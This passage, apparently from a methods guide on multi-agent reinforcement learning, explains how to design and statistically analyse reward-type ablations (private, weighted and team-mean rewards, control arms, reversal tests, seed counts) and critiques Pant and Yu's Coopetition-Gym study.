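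A competitive arm is worth adding only if the claim covers competition. One simple version subtracts the average of the other agents' payoffs from the agent's own. In the coin game, this turns payoffs of 12, 9 and 6 into rewards of 4.5, 0 and −4.5, which add up to zero.

### Control arms

A control arm changes only the scale of the rewards, or only the noise, and leaves the incentives as they were.

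To control for scale, the experimenter multiplies the private reward by a constant so that its standard deviation matches that of the arm under study. Both standard deviations can be measured beforehand by letting the agents act at random. If the ranking of A and B reverses in this arm, the reversal can happen without a change of incentives. A control that adds a constant to the reward needs more care, because if agents can affect how long an episode lasts, a positive constant at every step rewards them for prolonging it.

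An experimenter can add noise by running a second copy of the environment with the same policies and adding payoffs from the copy to each agent's reward. The agent cannot affect the copy, so the expected reward of every action shifts by the same amount and the best responses stay the same. Like real noise from other agents, this noise shrinks as the policies become less random. A centralised critic that receives the other agents' actions should also receive the actions in the copy. Otherwise it cannot subtract their effects, and the added noise will put centralised training at a disadvantage it would not have under a real shared reward.

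Potential-based shaping is a different kind of control, which changes the rewards and the course of learning but keeps the equilibria. The experimenter assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an additional reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the algorithm multiplies rewards for each step of delay. In the foraging game, the potential might be higher when an agent is closer to food. With γ = 1, an agent that moves one step closer and then one step back gains and loses the same amount, so it cannot collect reward by walking back and forth.

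Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping rewards leave the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged, however many of the agents receive them. The potential Φ must depend only on the state, and γ must be the discount factor the agent uses in learning. In a finite episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The agent cannot influence the starting state s_0, but it may influence the final state s_T, so the potential should be zero at the end of every episode.

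Potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to an agent's initial value estimates, which changes how the agent explores. If adding only potential-based shaping reverses the ranking of A and B, the comparison depends on how the agents search among the equilibria of the same game. That makes it harder to attribute a reversal in another arm to incentives.

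### What counts as the same algorithm

Two rows of a results table can share a name but come from different procedures. In every arm, the experimenter should use the same network sizes, the same amount of training data, the same information for each component to receive, and the same clipping or normalisation of rewards. The number of critics can also change by accident, because one critic can serve all the agents with a team reward, but each agent needs its own estimate with private rewards. Giving every agent its own critic in all arms avoids this difference.

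The experimenter also has to decide whether the agents share one policy network. Willis and colleagues gave each agent its own so that they could learn different behaviour. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner once the agents shared rewards. It picked no apples but received a share of the reward for the apples others picked. A shared network might have made this division of labour harder to learn, and so weakened the effect of sharing rewards.

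Value-decomposition methods raise a more basic problem, because they assume that all agents have the same reward. VDN (value decomposition networks) gives each agent its own estimate of the value of each action, adds up the estimates for the chosen actions, and trains the sum to predict the team's future reward. QMIX replaces the sum with a network in which a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's estimate. In both methods, if each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the joint action has the highest team estimate. When the agents have different rewards, there is no shared reward for the team estimate to predict.

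An implementer might solve this by adding up the private rewards, but the algorithm would then learn from a team reward in an arm labelled private. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. If all four outcomes are equally common in the training data, VDN estimates that each player's cooperation adds 2 to the total, so both players cooperate. An independent learner trained on its own payoff learns to defect. VDN would therefore appear to have overcome the dilemma, when summing the rewards had removed it.

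Training each agent's estimate on its own reward, without the sum, avoids the mislabelling but turns VDN into ordinary independent Q-learning. A third option is to keep a separate sum for each player's reward, built from the same estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma, these sums conflict. Player 2's cooperation raises player 1's reward by 3.5 on average, so fitting the sum for player 1 requires player 2's estimate to be higher for cooperation than for defection. But cooperating lowers player 2's own reward by 1.5 on average, so fitting the sum for player 2 requires the opposite.

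Pant and Yu trained sixteen algorithms, including VDN and QMIX, with all three rewards. They chose algorithms that they considered compatible with the ablation without special modifications, but they do not explain in their descriptions of the algorithms and rewards how VDN and QMIX use private rewards. Readers would need to know this before relying on those results. In a new ablation, it is safer to run value-decomposition methods only in arms where all agents have the same reward, and to report independent Q-learning under its own name in the other arms.

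### Frozen or retuned settings

Pant and Yu froze the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rates that are chosen before training. They used the values from each algorithm's original paper where possible and did no tuning for individual environments. This saves compute and leaves little room to favour one algorithm. It also tests a practical case, in which somebody uses an algorithm with its published settings under a new reward.

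The case for retuning is that published settings usually suit the reward they were chosen for. In Wolpert and Tumer's bar experiment, the best temperature was about ten times as high for one kind of reward as for another. If the settings are frozen, algorithm A may lose to algorithm B in a new arm only because B's settings happen to transfer better. To find out which algorithm is better when both are well tuned, the experimenter should retune each one in every arm with the same number of trials and an equally wide range of settings.

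Tuning for the highest average payoff, which is the same as the average private reward, can select settings that prevent selfish agents from learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who act at random average 2.25, while two who have learned to defect average 1. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on single-player versions of their games, where a higher reward does mean better learning. With one player, the private and team-mean rewards are also identical, so the tuning runs are the same for both arms. But a single-player game has no noise from other agents, so the chosen settings may suit the less noisy arms better. Tuning each agent against partners with fixed policies, separately in every arm, would keep some of that noise.

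With two algorithms, eight arms and ten seeds, an ablation with frozen settings takes 160 training runs. Retuning both algorithms in every arm, with twelve settings tried on three seeds each, would add 576. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the settings first and then retune both algorithms only in the arms where their order changed. If the reversal disappears after retuning, the frozen settings caused it. Poor settings are a much less likely explanation if the reversal remains.

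### When only the scale changes

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, by Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), shows how much the scale of rewards can matter. It studies peer-incentive methods, in which agents reward or penalise one another to encourage cooperation. In one such method, MATE, cooperating agents send each other tokens worth a fixed amount of reward.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. With tokens worth 1, cooperating with a defector yields −3 + 1 = −2, which is no worse than defecting. If every payoff is ten times as large, cooperating with a defector yields −30 + 1 = −29, while defecting yields −20. The dilemma is the same, but the tokens are now too small to resolve it.

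Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, which replaces fixed tokens with differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the most negative reply to its own reward, and a matching adjustment raises the reward of the agent that did worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, this eventually swaps the two players' rewards when only one defects, so the defector ends up with −3 and its partner with 0. Multiplying the payoffs by ten also multiplies the differences by ten.

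The experiments compared DRIVE with the peer-incentive methods MATE, LIO and inequity aversion in four environments, with 20 runs per method. The environments were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, coin-collecting games for two and four agents, and an apple-harvesting game for twelve. Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training according to four schedules. The first steadily increased the rewards to five times their original size, and the second shrank them to about 2% of it. The third started at ten times the original size and rose in steps. The fourth made the rewards oscillate and fade while adding a constant of 0.001.

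MATE became much less cooperative in every case except the harvesting game with steadily growing rewards. It sometimes did worse than a plain learner without incentives, although it had been one of the two most cooperative methods in the coin and harvesting games with unchanging rewards. LIO avoided a decline only in the four-agent coin game, and inequity aversion did worse in both coin games. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero.

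The plain learner was also unaffected, because it normalised its returns (the discounted sums of future reward from which it learned). Before each update, it subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation, which cancels any positive multiplier. The peer-incentive methods used the same normalisation but were still affected. In an extended abstract of the same title, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) explain that normalising the combined reward cannot restore the original ratio between the incentives and the payoffs. For a method with fixed tokens, multiplying the payoffs therefore changes the game that the agents are learning to play, so the scale control is no longer neutral.

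Altmann and colleagues tuned the settings once, on unchanged rewards, so the experiments show what happens without retuning. They provide much less evidence about shifts in reward than about scale, since only one schedule added a constant and it was tiny. The graphs also include LOLA and POLA, two methods that try to influence how their opponents learn. The results for both come from earlier papers with unchanged rewards, so the claim that they are unaffected by reward changes depends on the mathematics of normalisation. That argument is exact for a multiplier but only approximate for an added constant in a finite episode, because returns near the end include fewer copies of the constant.

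Normalisation helps in an ablation by removing arbitrary differences, such as whether a team reward is a sum or a mean. It cannot make a noisy reward less noisy. It can also be used to test the code. If an algorithm normalises everything it learns from, multiplying the private reward by a constant should reproduce the original training run almost exactly.

### Checking that the arms differ

Before training, the experimenter should replay the same actions in every arm and check that the payoffs are identical and the rewards differ exactly as their formulas specify. The program should record the rewards as the algorithm receives them, after any clipping or normalisation, because those steps can remove the difference between two arms.

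Pant and Yu's software includes 101 fixed-action policies, from no cooperation to full cooperation in steps of one percentage point, which suit this check well. But the agents need different policies. If all three agents in the coin game put in three coins, each has a payoff of 9, so the private and team-mean rewards are both 9 and the check would pass even if the program had ignored the choice of arm.

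The experimenter can also change one agent's action and check how its reward responds. Putting in one more coin should lower that agent's private reward by 1/3 and raise its team-mean reward by 1/3. The experimenter should also measure how closely the private and team-mean rewards correlate in ordinary play. If the agents' payoffs nearly always rise and fall together, the arms are almost the same, so finding no reversal between them means little.

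### A design for the coin game

Suppose algorithm A is an independent learner with a critic, and algorithm B is the same learner except that its critic takes every agent's actions as input. The claim to test is that A earns the group a higher average payoff than B when rewards are private. Each episode is one round of the coin game. The experimenter starts with the published settings for both algorithms. If the ranking of A and B changes between two arms, the experimenter retunes both algorithms in those arms. The experiment omits a competitive arm because the claim does not cover competition, and it omits potential-based shaping because a one-round game has no sequence of states.

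The table lists the eight arms. The graded arms use Willis and colleagues' formula, so the rewards in each arm add up to the total payoff. The second column shows how an agent's reward changes when it puts in one more coin. The third column shows the standard deviation of the reward when every agent puts in a random number of coins from 0 to 6. The last column is for the manipulation check, in which the agents put in 0, 3 and 6 coins.

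| Arm | Effect of one more coin | Standard deviation | Rewards for 0, 3 and 6 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (D = 0) | −0.33 | 2.00 | 12, 9, 6 |
| D = 0.1 | −0.17 | 1.68 | 11.25, 9, 6.75 |
| D = 0.2 | −0.05 | 1.48 | 10.71, 9, 7.29 |
| D = 0.3 | +0.04 | 1.36 | 10.31, 9, 7.69 |
| D = 0.5 | +0.17 | 1.22 | 9.75, 9, 8.25 |
| Team mean (D = 1) | +0.33 | 1.15 | 9, 9, 9 |
| Scale control: private × 0.58 | −0.19 | 1.15 | 6.93, 5.20, 3.46 |
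| Noise control: team mean plus noise | +0.33 | 2.00 | 9, 9, 9 on average |

Each agent's payoff in this game depends heavily on what the others put in, so the private reward is noisier than the team mean, unlike in the examples with separate tasks. An independent learner needs about four times as many rounds under the private reward to detect the effect of its own coins. The noise control therefore adds noise to the team mean. To generate the noise, it takes the team mean from a separate copy of the game, subtracts its average and multiplies the result by 1.41. This arm then matches the private reward in standard deviation and in the size of a coin's effect, but the effect has the opposite sign. If A beats B under the private reward but loses in this arm, neither the scale nor the amount of noise can easily explain the reversal.

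The arms at 0.2 and 0.3 lie on either side of the threshold of 1/4, where the incentive is weakest. An independent learner needs about thirty times as many rounds to detect the effect of a coin in these arms as it does under the private reward. The experimenter should therefore choose a training length long enough for these two arms and use it in all eight. With shorter training, an algorithm could appear indifferent to the reward near the threshold only because it had too little time to learn.

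## Scoring the arms and testing for a reversal

Once the runs have finished, the easiest mistake is to score each arm in its own reward. Suppose that n agents each have a payoff of π and that every weight is D. The weighted reward is then:

R = π + (n − 1)Dπ = (1 + (n − 1)D)π

If the agents behave identically in the private and weighted arms, their return, which is the total reward over an episode, is higher in the weighted arm by the factor 1 + (n − 1)D. An experimenter might subtract the private return from the weighted return, divide by the weighted return, and call the result the share due to the other agents' payoffs. With unchanged behaviour, that share is:

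(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D)

This share is 29% for two agents with a weight of 0.4, 60% for four agents with a weight of 0.5, and 1 − 1/n for n agents with a weight of 1. It follows from the arithmetic alone, so any published share of this kind, including those Pant and Yu report, has to be compared with it.

If the share for two agents with a weight of 0.4 is 35% instead of 29%, their total payoff must have risen by about 10%, because 1/(0.65 × 1.4) is 1.10. The calculation also holds for unequal payoffs, as long as all the weights are equal and the reward has no extra term such as M_i.

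With unequal weights, scoring by reward can even reverse a ranking when nobody's behaviour has changed. Take a firm whose reward puts a weight of 0.8 on a platform's payoff, while the platform's reward puts no weight on the firm's. Algorithms A and B produce the same payoffs in both arms:

| | Firm's payoff | Platform's payoff | Total payoff | Total weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 17.2 |
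| Algorithm B | 5 | 8 | 13 | 19.4 |

A scores higher on private reward, but B scores higher on weighted reward. The ranking reverses only because the weighted reward counts the platform's payoff 1.8 times and the firm's once.

### A common measure

The experimenter can compare the arms using a common measure, computed the same way in every arm from the logged payoffs and actions. Total payoff is the usual first choice. It doesn't show how the agents divide the total, so the experimenter should also report the lowest payoff or the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same payoff and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Behaviour, such as the share of coins agents put into the pot, helps explain the payoffs.

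In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) simulated an economy in which a government learned to set taxes for 100 households, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma trained the government on three objectives (raising output per person, reducing inequality, and both together) and measured output and inequality under each. The basic income reduced inequality when the objective included reducing inequality, but Sharma found no clear effect on inequality when the government was rewarded only for output.

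Selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma earn less once they have learned to defect, so a low total payoff does not always mean poor learning. To check whether the agents have learned, the experimenter can retrain one agent while the others' policies stay fixed, and measure how much more of its own reward it earns. If it gains almost nothing, the agents have learned the game they were given.

The choice of common measure can itself create or remove a reversal. Here are possible results for two algorithms in the three-agent coin game:

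| Arm | Algorithm | Coins put in | Payoffs | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A | 0, 3, 6 | 12, 9, 6 | 27 | 6 |
| Private | B | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Team mean | A | 6, 6, 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Team mean | B | 6, 6, 3 | 10, 10, 13 | 33 | 10 |

A leads B by 3 in total payoff in both arms, so changing the reward does not affect that comparison. On lowest payoff, B leads by 2 in the private arm and A leads by 2 in the team-mean arm, so the ranking reverses. Neither measure is wrong, but an experimenter who looks at both and reports only one can choose whether to report a reversal.

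Expressing the same measure on a different scale has a milder effect. If A earns 10% more than B in both arms, and payoffs are three times as high in the team-mean arm, A's lead triples in coins but stays the same in per cent. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe an example from a medical trial. Ultrasound scans reduced the share of infants who later had hip treatment from 97% to 68% in one group and from 32% to 28% in another. The effects differed strongly between the groups in percentage points (P < 0.001) but not clearly as ratios (P = 0.14). White and Elbourne note that changing the scale can usually remove a difference in the size of an effect, but not a difference in its direction. They recommend choosing the scale before analysing the data, and the same advice applies to the choice between total and lowest payoff.

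The experimenter must also settle when in training to take the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that some published Atari scores were the highest an algorithm reached during training, while others were its scores at the end. This was part of the reason an algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one called DER. When they scored DER by CURL's method, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

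### A change in size and a change in sign

The *gap* in an arm is algorithm A's average score minus algorithm B's on the common measure. The *interaction* between algorithm and reward is the gap in one arm minus the gap in the other. A nonzero interaction means the reward affects how far A is ahead or behind. A reversal is a stronger finding, because the gap must be positive in one arm and negative in the other.

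Suppose A leads by 8 in the private arm and trails by 3 in the team-mean arm, and each gap has a standard error of 2. The interaction is 8 − (−3) = 11, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. This gives z = 3.9, well beyond the usual 5% threshold of 1.96, so the reward clearly affects A's lead. But true gaps of +8 and 0 would also produce a strong interaction, so this result does not show that B is better in the team-mean arm.

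Medical statisticians have a test for reversals, which they use to check whether a drug that helps one group of patients harms another. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published it in 1985, and Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain the two-group version in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*. The null hypothesis is that there is no reversal, meaning that A is at least as good as B in both arms or B is at least as good as A in both. If the two estimated gaps have the same sign, the test statistic is zero. If the signs differ, the experimenter divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and takes the smaller square. In the example, the squares are (8/2)² = 16 and (−3/2)² = 2.25, so the statistic is 2.25.

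This number measures how far the estimates are from the nearest pair of gaps without a reversal, which here is +8 and 0. That pair is 1.5 standard errors away, and 1.5² = 2.25. The hardest case to rule out is a very large lead in one arm and an exact tie in the other. In that case, the estimated gap in the tied arm has the opposite sign half the time, so the p-value is half the upper tail of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 2.25, this gives p = 0.067. Because 2.25 is below the 5% cut-off of 2.71, the data do not establish a reversal, despite the clear interaction. To establish one, both estimated gaps have to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. A gap of −3.3 instead of −3 would have been just enough.

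With more than two arms, the experimenter adds up the squares separately for the positive and negative gaps and takes the smaller sum. The formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives a 5% cut-off of 4.23 for three arms and 9.29 for eight. Adding a third arm with a gap of +1 to the example would leave the statistic at 2.25 but raise its p-value to 0.15. An experimenter who expects a reversal between the private and team-mean arms should therefore name those two in advance and test them alone. The formula also assumes the gaps are independent, so each arm should have its own seeds.

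Finding a significant difference between A and B in only one arm does not show that the reward matters, although people often draw that conclusion. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference about groups of patients. If A leads by 5 in one arm and by 1 in the other, each with a standard error of 2, only the first lead is significant. But the difference between the leads, which is the interaction, is 4 with a standard error of 2.83 (z = 1.4). This is weak evidence that the reward changes A's lead.

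The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated trials in which a treatment helped some groups of patients and harmed others. In one case with five groups, an ordinary interaction test detected that the effect differed between groups 77% of the time, while the Gail–Simon test detected the change of direction only 4% of the time. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) also found that tests for a change of sign generally have much less power than tests for a change of size, and attributes this to the broader null hypothesis, which allows many pairs of gaps. Boos and colleagues worried that researchers who found no change of direction would dismiss the interaction as unimportant. In an ablation, that would be a mistake if A's lead of 8 disappeared when the agents shared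 rewards, because anyone choosing an algorithm for a team would want to know this even if B never took the lead.

### How many seeds

Suppose the standard errors of 2 in the example came from ten seeds per algorithm in each arm, and the true gaps are +8 and −3. If the experimenter repeated the experiment, the interaction would be significant 97% of the time, but the Gail–Simon test would detect the reversal only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 28 seeds per algorithm in each arm. The −3 gap determines this number because the +8 gap is already easy to detect.

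To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δ at the 5% level, each algorithm needs about this many seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this kind of calculation to runs whose success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per configuration, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Detecting an interaction of the same size as a gap takes twice as many seeds per algorithm in each arm, because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two.

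Many experiments use far fewer seeds. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) initially compared its method with four others using five seeds and could not show a difference. With fifteen seeds, the difference from each was significant at p < 0.002. Simulations based on the original runs showed that five seeds were too few for a reliable test. If a competing method's worst-case score was 1.5 times as high (higher is worse), the test had a 33% chance of detecting the difference with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

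An experimenter cannot always tell from the first few runs whether more are needed. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the 95% interval had a half-width of about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate the noise, then calculating how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest difference that would matter. For a reversal, that means the smallest difference that would matter in either arm.

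Giving A and B the same seeds within an arm can reduce the noise in the gap. If lucky starting conditions help both algorithms, subtracting one score from the other removes some of that luck. When the two scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. In Sharma's economy, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With 22 seeds and the combined objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent.

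An ablation may benefit less from pairing. Sharma compared two versions of one system with the same learning algorithm, whereas two different algorithms soon use their random numbers in different ways, so their scores may be almost uncorrelated. Pairing would then do little to reduce the noise in the gap, and a negative correlation would increase it. The experimenter can measure the correlation in the pilot.

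Adding seeds is also an inefficient way to reduce evaluation noise. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent on a small grid world with 30 seeds each, then evaluated every trained agent three more times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76% of its variation came from chance in the evaluation episodes. For a measure like that, running more evaluation episodes with the same trained agents is more efficient, but those episodes do not count as additional seeds.

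Reveron-Fonseca tested paired differences with a sign-flip test, which does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If A and B are equally good, each seed's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed average with the averages from every possible pattern of signs. Five seeds give 32 patterns. Even if A wins on every seed, the observed pattern and its opposite are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. With seven seeds, it can be as low as 0.016.

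### Intervals and averages

A bootstrap interval is another way to avoid assuming a bell curve. The experimenter draws a new sample of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap, repeating this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these gaps. When there are several environments, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each environment. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and used the runs from one algorithm to check these intervals. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

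That result came from pooling 26 games, so it does not show that ten seeds are enough for a bootstrap in one environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t intervals to give tight results. The paper advises checking the distribution of scores to see whether a t interval is valid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives similar advice.

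The confidence interval should be for the gap between the algorithms, not for each algorithm's score. If A averages 3 points more than B and each average has a standard error of 1, the 95% intervals for their scores overlap. But the gap has a standard error of 1.41, so its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests because a test reduces the result to yes or no. In the earlier example, intervals of 4.1 to 11.9 in the private arm and −6.9 to 0.9 in the team-mean arm are more useful than a p-value of 0.067, because they show that B could be far ahead in the team-mean arm or A could be slightly ahead.

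Agarwal and colleagues also popularised the *interquartile mean* in this field. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so a few extreme scores have little effect on it. In an ablation, it can hide a reversal caused by a few failed runs. Suppose that, in the private arm, A scores 9 on all eight seeds, while B scores 10 on six and 0 on two. A leads by 1.5 on the ordinary mean, but B leads by 1 on the interquartile mean. If A still scores 9 on every seed in the team-mean arm and B scores 10 on every seed, the ordinary means reverse between the arms and the interquartile means do not. The interquartile mean describes a typical run, while the ordinary mean estimates the expected score of a single run, including the chance that it fails. The experimenter should choose between them in advance and report the number of failures either way.

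### Leaders that change by chance

After a change of reward, a different algorithm can lead in many environments without any true reversal. If two algorithms are equally good in both arms, noise alone changes the leader half the time, or in about ten of twenty environments. If one is truly ahead by one standard error in both arms, it still appears to lead in one arm and trail in the other 27% of the time, or in about five of twenty environments. With sixteen equally good algorithms, noise would almost always change the leader.

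To estimate how often the leader changes by chance, an experimenter can split one arm's seeds into two halves and count how often the leader differs between them. Both halves use the same reward, so any difference is due to chance. This baseline is somewhat too high because each half has fewer seeds than a full arm, but a count of leader changes between arms that does not exceed it is weak evidence that the reward matters.

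Comparing the best algorithm from each family adds a different problem, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a lucky one. If seven independent learners and nine centralised methods are all equally good, and each average has a standard error of 1, the highest average will be about 1.35 above the true level for the independent learners and about 1.49 above it for the centralised methods. That difference is small, but the bias grows in proportion to the noise, which can depend on the reward. If the standard error doubles for only the centralised methods in one arm, the best of them will appear to lead there by about 1.6. If it doubles for only the independent learners in the other arm, the best of them will appear to lead there by about 1.2, so the leading family will change between arms because of noise alone.

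The experimenter should choose the best algorithm in each family with one set of seeds and estimate the gap between them with another. They should also report whether the same two algorithms were chosen in both arms. If the pairs differ, the result applies to the best available member of each family and does not show a reversal for any particular pair.

### Many environments at once

The Gail–Simon test has a false-positive rate of up to 5%. Across twenty environments in which A has a large lead in one arm and an exact tie in the other, the test would report one false reversal on average and would have a 64% chance of reporting at least one. Correcting for multiple comparisons is standard in statistics but not in multi-agent learning. For example, *MAGIC* (2026) compares its algorithm with others using paired t-tests on five seeds, without correcting for the number of comparisons, and calls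 the p-values descriptive.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With one test in each of twenty environments, each p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/19 to the next, 0.05/18 to the third, and so on until one fails. It limits the chance of any false positive to the same 5% and never gives fewer significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.004 and 0.02, and the others are all above 0.05, one reversal is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and three under Benjamini–Hochberg.

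Researchers may care more about how many environments reverse than about which ones. The method in *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) gives minimum numbers of positive and negative effects, with at most a 5% chance that any of its conclusions is wrong. It can often show that more effects are positive than individual tests can identify. Applied to all 40 gaps from twenty environments and two arms, it might show that A leads in at least 15 environments with private rewards and that B leads in at least 8 with team rewards. At least three environments must then be in both groups, and so have reversed, because 15 + 8 is three more than twenty. The guarantee covers every subset of the gaps, so a researcher can choose to look at one mechanism class after seeing the data. The method requires the tests to be independent.

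No correction helps if the experimenter chooses the environments after seeing the results. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed data from 14 StarCraft maps on which QMIX had beaten VDN. The difference disappeared when they kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a normal number for papers in the field. A third of the 75 cooperative multi-agent learning papers they surveyed gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

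Pooling environments into one average reduces noise, but the environment with the largest payoffs can dominate the result. Suppose A earns 10% more than B in four environments where payoffs are about 100,000, and 2% less in a fifth where they are about 5 million. A earns a total of 40,000 more than B in the first four and 100,000 less in the fifth, so B has the higher average even though A is better in four of the five. Averages of raw returns carry this risk, and Pant and Yu use them for their mechanism classes.

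The usual solution is to rescale each environment between two reference points. In the coin game, the total payoff when nobody gives anything, 18, could count as 0, and the maximum, 36, as 1. The reference points must be the same in every arm, because otherwise the pooled gap could change just because they did. Another algorithm's score is a poor reference point. Agarwal and colleagues found that dividing scores on 16 games by those of PPO, a standard algorithm, made the average depend heavily on a few of the games.

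They also suggest the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B in a randomly chosen environment. It is unaffected by scale, but it gives a tiny lead as much weight as a huge one. Any score pooled across environments can hide reversals in opposite directions, so each environment's gap should appear beside it.

### Runs that diverge

Some training runs end in numerical errors and have no final score. Pant and Yu mark these cases in their tables and exclude them from the rankings, which is better than averaging the remaining runs without saying so. But excluding them can still mislead when the reward affects how often an algorithm fails this way.

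For example, suppose A averages 20 in both arms. In the private arm, B completes all ten runs and averages 18. In the team-mean arm, B averages 24 in six runs and diverges in the other four. If the experimenter excludes the diverged runs, A leads by 2 in the private arm and B leads by 4 in the team-mean arm. If the experimenter instead scores each diverged run as 10, the payoff from acting at random, B averages 18.4 in the team-mean arm and A leads in both arms.

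The first calculation describes how well B does when it works, and the second describes what a user who cannot repeat a failed run should expect. The experimenter should report both, along with the number of failures, and call the result a reversal without qualification only if the reversal appears in both calculations. Runs that stopped because the computing budget ran out need a separate label, since they might have finished normally. Replacing diverged runs with new seeds until ten succeed produces the same bias as leaving the failures out.

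## The Coopetition-Gym study examined

Pant and Yu's study is the most complete example of a reward-type ablation so far. They conclude that the reward often decides whether independent learning or centralised training does better. Their evidence is weaker than their text suggests, partly because it is unclear what the logged scores measure.

### The design

Each of the four mechanism classes has five environments. In the interdependence class, payoffs depend only on what the agents currently contribute. In the trust class, agents also gain or lose trust in one another, and trust falls about three times as fast as it builds. In the collective action class, teams split what they produce. In the reciprocity class, agents respond to how their partners have recently behaved. According to the study's tables, an environment has two to six agents and lasts 40 to 200 steps. At each step, every agent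 chooses how much of its resources to contribute, expressed as a single number.

Four of the environments imitate real cases: the LCD venture between Samsung and Sony, the Renault–Nissan alliance, the volunteers who maintain the Apache web server, and Apple's App Store. Pant and Yu compared the simulations with the historical record on checklists of 55 or 60 items, and the scores ranged from 82% to 98%. The scores measure how realistic the simulations are, so they add no support to the comparisons between algorithms.

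Pant and Yu trained all sixteen algorithms with all three rewards, normally for a million steps. They left one centralised method out of the nine two-agent environments because it treats the other agents as an average, which makes no sense with only one other agent. The original runs used seven seeds. Pant and Yu later added three more in many cases, and six more for some algorithms in the Apache environment. The whole project cost about $10,500 in rented computing.

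Pant and Yu count 8,683 runs with a recorded learning curve, which is a better guide to the size of the ablation than the 25,708 files in the training dataset. Most of those files cannot be learning runs, because sixteen algorithms, twenty environments, three rewards and seven seeds make only 6,720 runs, and the later seeds added about 1,770. Much of the rest probably comes from the 101 fixed-action policies, which need 14,140 runs to cover every environment with seven seeds under a single reward.

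### The change of leader

The App Store environment is the main example. The gap below is the return of the best independent learner minus that of the best centralised method, as a percentage of the latter:

| Reward | Gap | Leading family |
|---|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% | Independent |
| Weighted | −1.7% | Centralised |
| Team-mean | −3.5% | Centralised |

Pant and Yu report that the leading family changed between the private and weighted rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. In 9 of those 11, the change was in the same direction as in the App Store. The paragraph that introduces this result gives the opposite direction, with centralised methods leading under the private reward. This is probably a slip, because the table, the graph and the later text agree with one another.

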